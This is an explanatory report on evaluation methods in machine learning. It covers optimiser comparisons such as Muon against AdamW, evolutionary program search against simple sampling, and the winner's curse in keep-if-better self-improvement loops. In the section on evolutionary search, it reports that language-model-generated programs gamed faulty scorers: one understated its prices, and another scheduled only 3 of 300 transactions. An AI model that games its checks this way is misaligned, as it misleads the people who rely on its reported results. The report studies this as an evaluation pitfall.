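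The planned length of a run also affects comparisons. Apte, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, trained a 772-million-parameter model with schedules of different lengths. After 31 billion tokens, the run scheduled to end there had a much lower loss than one scheduled to last twice as long, whose learning rate was still high, although both had seen identical data. Comparing a finished run of a new optimiser with the halfway point of a long AdamW run would therefore show a large gain even if the optimisers were the same.

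Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate decayed. Changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster early in training and then level off at a higher value. They suspect such an effect favoured Muon in one part of the Kimi study, which compared models before their learning rates had fully decayed.

Other experiments show the same reversals. In one of Schlotthauer and colleagues' comparisons, Lion had the fastest start and the lowest average loss over the whole run but fell behind later, so stopping early would have made it look like the winner. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes for training with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, at a much larger scale, using a 30-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion tokens. The ranking didn't settle until well past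 150 billion tokens, and the weaker recipes often looked better at first.

A fair test compares the final losses of runs whose learning rates have fully decayed, so studying several training budgets takes a lot of compute because each needs its own run. Ajroldi and colleagues instead trained once at a constant learning rate and, for each budget, branched off a short run that decayed the learning rate over the final 20 per cent of the tokens. They estimate that this took roughly half the compute of separate full runs.

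### Does the advantage fade in larger models?

Some of the gain survives good tuning. All four matrix-based optimisers were roughly 1.3 times as fast as the tuned AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters. Apte and colleagues also found that NorMuon, a refinement of Muon, beat a tuned AdamW at every training length they tried, with both 125 and 772 million parameters. But in Wen and colleagues' results, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as the models grew:

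| Parameters | Muon's lead at the basic data ratio, in nats | Muon's lead at 8 times that ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The last figure corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.1 times, which made no visible difference to what the models could do. The AdamW model averaged 67.2 per cent over ten benchmark tasks, and the Muon model averaged 67.0. NAdamW, which makes only a small change to how AdamW uses its running average, had almost the same loss as Muon.

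Wen and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict the loss from both model size and data. At 7 billion parameters and the basic data ratio, these predict a higher loss for Muon than for AdamW, but only by about 0.002 nats. The formulas' average error on the losses they were fitted to is 0.003 to 0.005 nats, so this is very weak evidence about which optimiser would do better.

Qiu and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the decline may come from poor tuning. A full sweep for every large model would take too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for larger ones. Qiu and colleagues derived a separate rule for each optimiser. They scaled the learning rate so that each layer's output would change by about the same amount per step regardless of the layer's width, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon,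 SOAP and an older matrix-based method called Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

When Qiu and colleagues then scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. With no scaling, the advantage shrank rapidly as the models grew. So a comparison can be unfair to the new optimiser as well as to the baseline, and an unsuitable scaling rule can produce a decline much like the one Wen and colleagues reported. Qiu and colleagues checked their own rules by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in larger models, for AdamW as well as its rivals, and none of these changes improved the results.

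Wen and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each optimiser's settings rather than reusing AdamW's for Muon. But at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the predictions with a full sweep only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best. At the basic data ratio they did 20 runs with AdamW, two with Muon and one with SOAP. SOAP's single run reached a loss of 2.940, well behind AdamW's 2.905, probably because its predicted settings were poor, since SOAP was ahead at the three larger data ratios. Muon reached 2.891 with the predicted learning rate and 2.886 with twice that rate, which raises its speed-up from about 1.13 to about 1.18. At the next two data ratios, doubling the rate made Muon worse, so the formula did not always err in the same direction.

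The two studies are also closer than their headline figures suggest. Qiu and colleagues developed their scaling rules at 20 tokens per parameter, Wen and colleagues' basic data ratio. At that ratio, Wen and colleagues' losses imply a speed-up of almost 1.2 for Muon in the largest model. Their figure of 1.1 comes from training on eight times as much data. The remaining disagreement, between 1.2 and 1.4, could come from the scaling rules, the data, or the batch size, and neither study varied all of these. Qiu and colleagues have the stronger evidence that Muon's settings suited the larger models, because they tested changes to those settings, but their results don't show what happens with far more training data.

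Some of the original researchers later tried to stop the decline by changing the optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, a wrapper for AdamW, Muon and other optimisers. It drops weight decay for the main weight matrices and holds each matrix's norm constant, so the learning rate directly controls how far the weights rotate at each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster than the fitted AdamW curve, and its advantage grew with longer training. Ordinary Muon was about 10 per cent faster.

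Hyperball also makes tuning easier. As the models became deeper or wider, the best learning rate with Hyperball varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions. A team that tunes a small model and reuses its learning rate in a large one would lose less with Hyperball. In practice, that may matter more than a modest speed-up under perfect tuning.

The Hyperball paper's other results are harder to interpret. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's, but the researchers picked both sets of hyperparameters by hand. At 300 million parameters, AdamW gained almost that much from a better warm-up and batch size alone. In a public contest that counts training steps, AdamW's single baseline run needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, and AdamW with Hyperball reached 3.274 in 4,875. Hyperball gained almost nothing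 over a tuned Muon, as both versions took 3,325 steps and their losses differed by less than 0.001.

### Why careful studies still disagree

Even studies that tune carefully can rank the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues report that a 2025 benchmark by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi placed Mars and another AdamW relative, AdEMAMix, above Muon, whereas they found Muon clearly ahead of Mars. They think the main reason is batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out the noise.

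Hardware probably influenced both choices. Wen and colleagues had 128 of Google's chips, which need large batches to be fully used, while the other team appears to have mainly used one to eight Nvidia processors. Each group's ranking may be right for its own equipment.

Batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 130,000 tokens, close to the smaller study's, and still found Muon 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. They didn't test Mars or AdEMAMix, though, which could be even faster than Muon at that batch size. Tuning also differed. Wen and colleagues generally found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for models of 520 million parameters. The smaller study used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million, carrying these rates over from smaller models without retuning them for every optimiser. Wen and colleagues also improved Muon's results by giving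 it a separate learning rate for the layer that represents individual tokens.

Reusing a learning rate unchanged on a larger model is risky even with AdamW. Ajroldi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size together for models from 48 million parameters upwards, and found that the best learning rate scales roughly as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the best rate by a factor of about 2.6. Their formula's predictions missed the best measured rates by 37 per cent on average for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit.

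*Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, August 2026) concludes that matrix-based methods are a real advance but that "there is no context-free replacement" for AdamW. Rankings change with model size, data ratio, batch size, schedule, tuning effort and which resource the user wants to save. In Xu's example, a matrix-based method saves 20 per cent of the tokens but makes each step 5 per cent slower, so it saves only 16 per cent of the time. A method that matches AdamW per token can still be the better choice if it needs much less memory, because the user can then train with larger batches.

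Xu is similarly cautious about the survey's most striking result. AdEMAMix's inventors used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 101 billion tokens that matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. Xu takes this as evidence that AdamW's way of averaging past gradients is too limited, but warns against expecting a twofold gain elsewhere.

### Is luck a bigger problem than tuning?

Wen and colleagues' tables give one loss per configuration, so they don't directly measure variation between seeds. But some runs are near-repeats, differing only in ε, a constant in AdamW's update so small that changing it should hardly matter. Across values of ε from 10^(−25) to 10^(−10), the losses stayed within 0.002 nats of each other in most settings, but differed by 0.006 nats at 520 million parameters. If these runs shared a seed and data order, runs with new seeds would probably vary more.

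Suppose, then, that the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.004 nats between seeds. This is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and a laboratory would need to measure its own value. Under the rule of 16 for the number of runs, the differences in this section compare as follows:

| Difference | Size in nats | In standard deviations | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twofold speed-up at 130 million parameters | 0.055 to 0.120 | 14 to 30 | 1 |
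| AdamW's gain from a better warm-up and batch size, 300 million | 0.035 | 9 | 1 |
| Muon's lead at 130 million, basic data ratio | 0.065 | 16 | 1 |
| Lion's loss from using AdamW's weight decay, 130 million | 0.013 | 3 | 2 |
| Muon's lead at 1.2 billion, 8 times the basic ratio | 0.004 | 1 | 16 |

In small models, a badly chosen learning rate has an effect more than ten times as large as this assumed noise, so a single run of each optimiser is enough to detect it. Someone checking a claimed twofold speed-up should therefore check how AdamW was tuned before checking the number of seeds.

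Random variation between runs matters much more for the small gaps that remain in large models. If two single runs differ by 0.004 nats and each has a standard deviation of 0.004, then a shift of one standard deviation in that difference could move Muon's speed-up from 1.1 to slightly below 1 or to nearly 1.3. Repeating the comparison 16 times would take 32 runs of 193 billion tokens each, or about 6 trillion tokens. Some teams do repeat large runs. Agrusa and colleagues found that the final gaps between their recipes were larger than the variation across three repeated runs at a trillion tokens.

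Running more seeds would not remove the tuning error. Wen and colleagues ignored improvements of less than 0.003 nats when tuning, and their predicted settings for AdamW gave losses up to 0.003 nats above the best. Muon's lead in the largest model is 0.004 nats, so even a small remaining difference in tuning between the two optimisers could account for most of it.

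## Does evolutionary program search beat simple sampling at the same budget?

A simple baseline for evolutionary program search is to have the same language model write many programs independently from scratch and keep the best one. On many tasks, this baseline comes close to evolutionary search when both have the same budget. Evolutionary search still does clearly better on some tasks, by a margin that depends on both the model and the task.

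### How a language model replaces random mutation

A genetic algorithm mutates its candidates by flipping bits at random. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, the candidates are programs and a language model rewrites them. *FrugalEvo* (2026) describes the general loop:

1. Run a starting program, score it, and store the program and its results in a database.
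2. Pick a parent program from the database, plus a few others for reference.
3. Show the language model the task, these programs, their results and a summary of earlier attempts, and ask it for a new program.
4. Run and score the new program, and add it to the database.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A popular test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each candidate program outputs the circles' positions and radii, and a short program checks that the packing is valid. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.63586.

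ShinkaEvolve extends the basic loop by keeping separate populations, rejecting new programs that are too similar to old ones, and choosing which of several language models to use next. Only results that simple sampling would not have reached with the same budget can be credited to these features, and developers often don't check this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that none of the developers had tried a random search with the same budget.

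### Two simple baselines and 20 dollars

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary program search with two simple baselines at the same budget. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then puts three that ran successfully into the prompt for the next 20, and starts afresh after ten rounds. It picks the three at random, regardless of their scores.

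The researchers tested the baselines on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, ten machine-learning competitions, and ten programming contests that ask for heuristics for hard optimisation problems. They compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve on the mathematical problems and the programming contests. For the machine-learning competitions they used AIDE, an evolutionary system built for that purpose. A fourth experiment, on designing AI agents, mainly exposed the effects of noisy scoring.

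| Test | Budget per problem | Independent sampling against the rival | Sequential sampling against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 9 problems | $20 | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| Machine-learning competitions, 10 | 24 hours | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |
| Heuristic design, 10 problems | 50 programs | 8 wins | 8 wins |

Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and that sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two ties, so independent sampling won on two problems and lost on five. It also did badly in the competitions. Sequential sampling did about as well as the specialised systems, with four wins and three losses, a margin that coin tosses would often give. The results show that a simple method can compete, which is all the paper's title claims,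 but they don't show that it is better.

The baselines won most clearly in heuristic design, where the budget was only 50 programs. ShinkaEvolve writes its programs one after another, and Gideoni and colleagues suggest that it may have used too many attempts on a poor early idea or on small edits. A larger budget might have let it recover.

ShinkaEvolve also had just one run per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. On circle packing, its total of 2.63598 narrowly beat sequential sampling's 2.63590. But only one of three ShinkaEvolve runs with a similarly plain prompt reached 2.63598, so a second run could well have turned that win into a loss, and some of its losses could likewise have become wins.

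Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the baselines' success. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive at its defaults, but they gave the baselines sensible values without much tuning. The budget was also generous compared with the roughly $12 that ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on their own circle-packing run.

The budget was still small compared with what some problems need. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The baselines found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with far more money and expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets, though they can't confirm this from their own data. They cite a later project on mathematical proofs in which a very simple pipeline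 competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

How the researchers set up a problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that bound for $20. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

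### Expert hints as hidden tuning

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as using circles of different sizes, putting larger ones near the centre, and trying a particular optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve found the 2.63598 packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the plain prompt.

A prompt is part of a method's configuration, so improving it is a form of tuning. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that an expert wrote the hints after watching ShinkaEvolve make mistakes. If so, those earlier runs were tuning runs, and the reported budget leaves out both the runs and the expert's time. Giving the variant this prompt and the baseline a plain one is as unfair as tuning only the variant's learning rate, but harder to notice because authors rarely list prompt wording among their hyperparameters.

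Six runs are weak evidence for the size of the effect. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed, all three runs with hints would be among those four one time in five. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) ran a larger test of wording in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, in which language models wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. A good program should stop reserving capacity for a connection that has become too weak to meet its target. Of the first 20 programs, 13 included such a rule when the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, compared with 3 of 20 when it hedged the same facts.

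Giving every method the same prompt removes the most obvious unfairness, but hints written for one method may not suit another, just as AdamW's weight decay did not suit Lion. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, independent sampling's best packing fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues therefore used prompts with minimal expert knowledge for their main comparison. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how each method would do with a prompt written for it.

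### Forty seeds instead of one

Most papers on evolutionary program search report one to three runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, made 40 runs of 200 iterations for each of three strategies on five tasks, all using the model GPT-5 mini. The strategies were OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs.

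The researchers applied the best-of-k estimator to the logs to estimate the expected best score for every combination of seeds and iterations. The table shows the results for two tasks. In Cloudcast, the program plans how to send data to many places at the lowest transfer cost. In transaction scheduling, it orders database operations so that they finish quickly. Higher scores are better in both, and the Cloudcast scores are in thousandths.

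| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Transactions, 1 seed | Transactions, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4,255 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4,229 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 4,766 | 21,277 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one seed and first with 40. The best choice therefore seems to depend on the number of runs, with AdaEvolve preferable for a single run and EvoX for 40.

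The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also differed between strategies. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, with a budget of about 800 programs, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. The number of iterations per run is therefore another setting to tune, and leaving it untuned can favour one strategy.

The figures for 40 seeds are less reliable than the rest of the analysis. With only 40 logged runs, the "expected" best of 40 is the highest score observed. EvoX's 1.82 comes from a single program, and another 40 runs might not produce one as good.

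EvoX's best program on Cloudcast may not be valid. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that appears to use the same runs, found that Cloudcast's scorer calculated the cost from data supplied by the program being scored. EvoX's best program lowered its calculated cost by understating its prices. After the researchers excluded that program, EvoX and AdaEvolve both led independent sampling by about 5 per cent, though at a smaller budget than 40 full runs. EvoX's rise from last to first could therefore be due to one program's understated prices.

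The highest transaction score is false. The checker confirmed that a schedule didn't repeat any transaction, but not that it included all of them. AdaEvolve's winning program was fast because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45. EvoX came last among the three with 40 seeds, but it was the only one whose best program scheduled every transaction.

The fault probably affected the single-seed ranking too. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used the trick. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 must have averaged about 3,900 to give the overall mean of 4,766, and without those two runs AdaEvolve would drop from first place to last. Running more seeds makes such exploits more likely to turn up, and taking the highest score then selects them. More runs reduce the noise in a comparison, but someone still has to check that the winning program solves the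 intended problem.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Evolutionary search can use far more tokens than independent sampling to generate the same number of programs. Its prompts include earlier programs and their results as well as the task, whereas prompts for independent sampling contain only the task. In the follow-up by Oved and colleagues, each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens under evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 under independent sampling. With the same number of tokens, sampling could make about six times as many attempts.

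The researchers repeated the comparison at equal token budgets and excluded the invalid programs. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded sampling's, as a range over the three strategies. The Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
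|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | – | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | – | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM | about 0% | – | 6 to 15% |

Evolution led simple sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons with GPT-5 mini, and Oved and colleagues conclude that its advantage largely disappears. Their Gemini results don't fit this conclusion, because evolution led by at least 6 per cent in all nine comparisons and by more than 50 per cent on Cloudcast.

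Matching budgets by tokens also changed the results less than the sixfold difference in token use might suggest. For GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead fell from 9 per cent at equal numbers of programs to 7 per cent at equal tokens. Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because its best scores had mostly stopped rising. Catching the faulty transaction schedules mattered far more, cutting AdaEvolve's score on that task from five times sampling's to 1.02 times.

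AlphaEvolve's celebrated gain on circle packing was only 0.07 per cent, so a 4 per cent lead is very large for that problem. Doubling the number of samples at the end of the GPT-5 mini test didn't improve the best packing, which suggests that sampling had levelled off well below what evolution could reach. Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling came much closer on the same problem, within 0.2 per cent of ShinkaEvolve, but it used a stronger model. Evolution may add less when the model can already write a very good program.

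The token comparison probably understates evolution's lead at large budgets. It ends where the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the logged evolutionary search, when evolution's scores were still rising.

### Which parts of the search do the work?

Where evolution does win, much of the benefit may come from its simplest feature, showing the model a good program to improve. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a method that keeps only the best program so far. Each round, the method samples 64 or 512 edits of that program from the model and switches to the best edit if that edit scores at least as well as the current program. Apart from the larger batches, this is the same procedure as the one-row algorithm that maximised the number of ones.

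With the same number of model responses, hill sampling clearly beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing, but not on a problem about sets of whole numbers. On a third problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several good programs, adding deliberately diverse ones, and evolving separate populations. None of these significantly improved on hill sampling, and most made the results worse. But with three seeds per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

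Later iterations may also do little more than adjust numbers. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve. Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit. About 30 per cent of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

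The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned the numbers in them with a conventional optimiser, which needed only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from partway through the run gave 0.886.

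The search had therefore used many language-model calls on work that an ordinary tuner can do with much less compute. The tuner still started from programs that evolution had produced, so the experiment doesn't show that the earlier iterations were unnecessary. A useful baseline would be to sample programs independently and tune the numbers in the best few. If this matched the evolutionary result, there would be little reason to run the evolutionary search on that problem.

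A conventional genetic algorithm can sometimes beat the language model, at least on one measure. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, evolved programs that design quantum error-correcting codes, which protect data by spreading it over many quantum bits. One measure of success was the total amount of data the codes could hold across eight code layouts. The language model's best program scored 704 after about 213,000 evaluations. A genetic algorithm that made mechanical changes to the same kind of program averaged 1,037 over five seeds, with 14,000 evaluations each.

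A code's distance is the smallest number of faulty quantum bits that can corrupt the data undetected, and it must be at least 3 to correct a single error. The genetic algorithm's codes all had distances of 2 or less, so none could correct errors, while the language model's search found some with a distance of 12. But as Cruz-Benito and colleagues acknowledge, only the language model's search received estimates of distance as feedback. Many of those estimates were too high. Each method did well on what its own score rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show which would find better codes if both had the same feedback.

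### A task where evolution kept improving

The network-control study by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari supports evolution better than most do, because it ran each method ten times. In its main simulation, four services with guaranteed speeds compete for capacity that can't satisfy all of them. Every run used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 proposed programs. Prompting alone drew all 64 independently, while evolution drew 16, then made 48 edits to the best ones, with feedback on how they had performed.

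Prompting alone gained little after its first few programs, whereas evolution kept improving. The researchers then tested each run's best program on 200 simulated signal patterns that had played no part in the search. On a scale where a simple fixed rule scores about 0 and a controller with perfect information scores about 1.05, the results were:

| Method | Mean over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
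|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.613 | – |
| Evolution starting from the expert rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |

Evolution from scratch scored twice as high on average as prompting alone, but both methods' scores varied a lot between runs. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from almost 0 to about 0.34. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a single evolutionary run would beat a single prompting run about three times in four. Both methods produced the same number of programs, but prompting alone used fewer tokens. Its scores had almost levelled off by the end of the run, so a few times as many samples would probably have narrowed the gap only slightly.

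A simpler version of the task, with one guaranteed service, supports the same conclusion. Language models wrote 144 programs without feedback, and none beat the best fixed division of capacity, which scored 0.930. Evolutionary search found a program that scored 0.940 and also worked on real radio equipment. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.953 in simulation over five seeds.

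In the four-service task, the hand-written rule beat both prompting and evolution from scratch by a wide margin. On average, evolution improved on the rule only when the researchers supplied a strong starting program. It scored 0.677 when it started from the rule itself and 0.712 when it started from a high-scoring program from an earlier evolutionary search. Starting from the rule is sensible, but the resulting score depends on an expert's work as well as 64 calls to a language model. A fair test of how much evolution added would also give the rule to the sampling baseline and ask for 64 independent improvements.

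## What happens when a noisy score decides which changes are kept?

A circle packing has an exact score, so a program that raises the score has found a better packing. Most changes to AI systems get a noisy score instead, from a few dozen test questions or one short training run. A search that keeps every change with a higher score will keep some that do nothing or make the system worse, and build later changes on top of them.

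### The keep-if-better loop

Hill sampling and the one-row algorithm that maximised the number of ones work in much the same way. They propose a change to the current version, score the result, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this step keep-if-better and note that many self-improving AI systems rely on it, whether they rewrite prompts, tools or programs. The incumbent is the version that a new candidate has to beat.

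AI agents now use the loop to do research. In AutoResearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits a training script, trains a model for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation loss falls. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) describes 66 hours of this kind of search for faster ways to simulate molecules. In Karpathy's loop, a small fall in validation loss may be luck, because another seed would have given a slightly different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the loop works because its signal is "scalar and unambiguous", but this variation makes small changes in the loss ambiguous.

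### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Suppose each round produces K candidates whose true effects have standard deviation s. The loop scores each candidate against the incumbent on n test items, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the difference between their scores on a single item has variance v, the noise in the measured gain has standard deviation e = √(v/n).

From here the arithmetic is the same as for a tuned configuration, with c(K) again the multiplier from the best-of-k formula. If everything follows a bell curve, then compared with the average candidate the winner

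- looks better by c(K)·√(s² + e²),
- is truly better by c(K)·s²/√(s² + e²).

The gap between the two, c(K)·e²/√(s² + e²), is the winner's curse, and in this loop it applies again in every round.

Take four candidates, for which c(4) is 1.03, with true effects that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a variance of 0.1 per item:

| Test items | Noise, in points | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
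|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| No noise | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With 16 items, the loop chooses almost at random. Random changes to something that already works usually make it worse, so the loop can record steady gains while its product deteriorates. Suppose the average candidate is 3 points worse than the current version. With 16 new items in each round, the loop accepts a change in 83 per cent of rounds. The accepted changes look about 7 points better than the current version but are actually 2.4 points worse. With 256 new items, it accepts a change in 46 per cent of rounds, and those changes look 1.6 points better but are actually 0.7 points worse.

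The example assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, all the candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same items, so if the incumbent happens to do badly on them, every candidate looks good by comparison. Hu and Tang's model includes this shared error, which doesn't change which candidate wins but can determine whether the winner is accepted.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

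Hu and Tang gave small Qwen language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, a one-sentence instruction for a task. Each round, they showed the model four mistakes made under the current instruction, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used the same items to choose between instructions in every round, and measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items.

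The first rewrite often helped, unsurprisingly, since the starting sentence contained so little information. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the model and task. The average effect of a rewrite ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 13.5 points, so it is realistic to assume that the average candidate is harmful.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main runs, which used eight seeds in each of four settings. This table compares the loops that accepted any rise in the score:

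| Selection items | Final score overstated by | True gain on TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | True gain on TREC, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 to 20 points | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| 256 | 1 to 5 points | 24.2 | 20.4 |

On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. More items did not clearly help on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

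A larger selection set also costs more to use. Hu and Tang tested this trade-off with GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, giving it the same number of evaluations whatever the size of its validation set. On TREC its true gain was about 19 points with 16 items or 256, because the smaller set let it try about ten times as many ideas. But with 16 items, its validation score put the gain at 38.8 points. When GEPA started from a good prompt instead, it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. A noisy score can therefore be good enough to steer a search and still be a very bad measure of what the search achieved. (GEPA's developers reported accuracy on separate test sets, so their published gains don't have this fault.)

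Measuring the gain properly can take few extra evaluations. A 20-round loop with four candidates and 16 items uses 1,280 evaluations, and scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items takes another 128. In the experiments, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

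### Would a stricter rule help?

An obvious response is to require more than just any rise in the score. If the average candidate changes performance by μ, which is negative when most changes do harm, and the errors are independent, the best rule for a single round is to accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s².

In the example where candidates are 3 points worse on average, this threshold is 2.9 points with 256 items. With 16 items it is 47 points, which in effect means keeping the incumbent.

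Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules over whole runs with 16 items. The first set a threshold of this kind using an earlier pilot run. The second chose the winner on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third was an ordinary significance test. None reliably beat greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score. On average, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1) and the split-sample rule 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The significance test rejected so many real improvements on TREC that it lost 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger.

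This is surprising, since the formula predicts that greedy acceptance should do damage. The probable reason is that the loop reuses its items. An incumbent accepted through luck keeps its inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat that score. Greedy acceptance therefore becomes stricter after the first success, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted against such an incumbent were 5.2 points too high, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for new items. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and when they drew new items every round in one setting, the final gain was no higher.

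Early rounds also matter more than late ones. In a later test with a newer model, the first round produced between 90 and 112 per cent of the final gain (above 100 where later rounds reduced the gain). If a strict rule had rejected a good first rewrite, later rounds would have had little chance to make up for it. Stricter rules may still help in loops with many small improvements to find, but these experiments didn't test such loops.

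### Scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

A scaffold is a program that decides how to use a language model on a problem, for example by asking it for an answer and then asking it to check that answer. Gideoni and colleagues searched for scaffolds in their fourth comparison of evolutionary search with simple sampling. They used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to look for one that would help a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, solve the AIME'24 competition problems. Each candidate got three attempts at the full set. The researchers then tested the best scaffold from each search on AIME'25.

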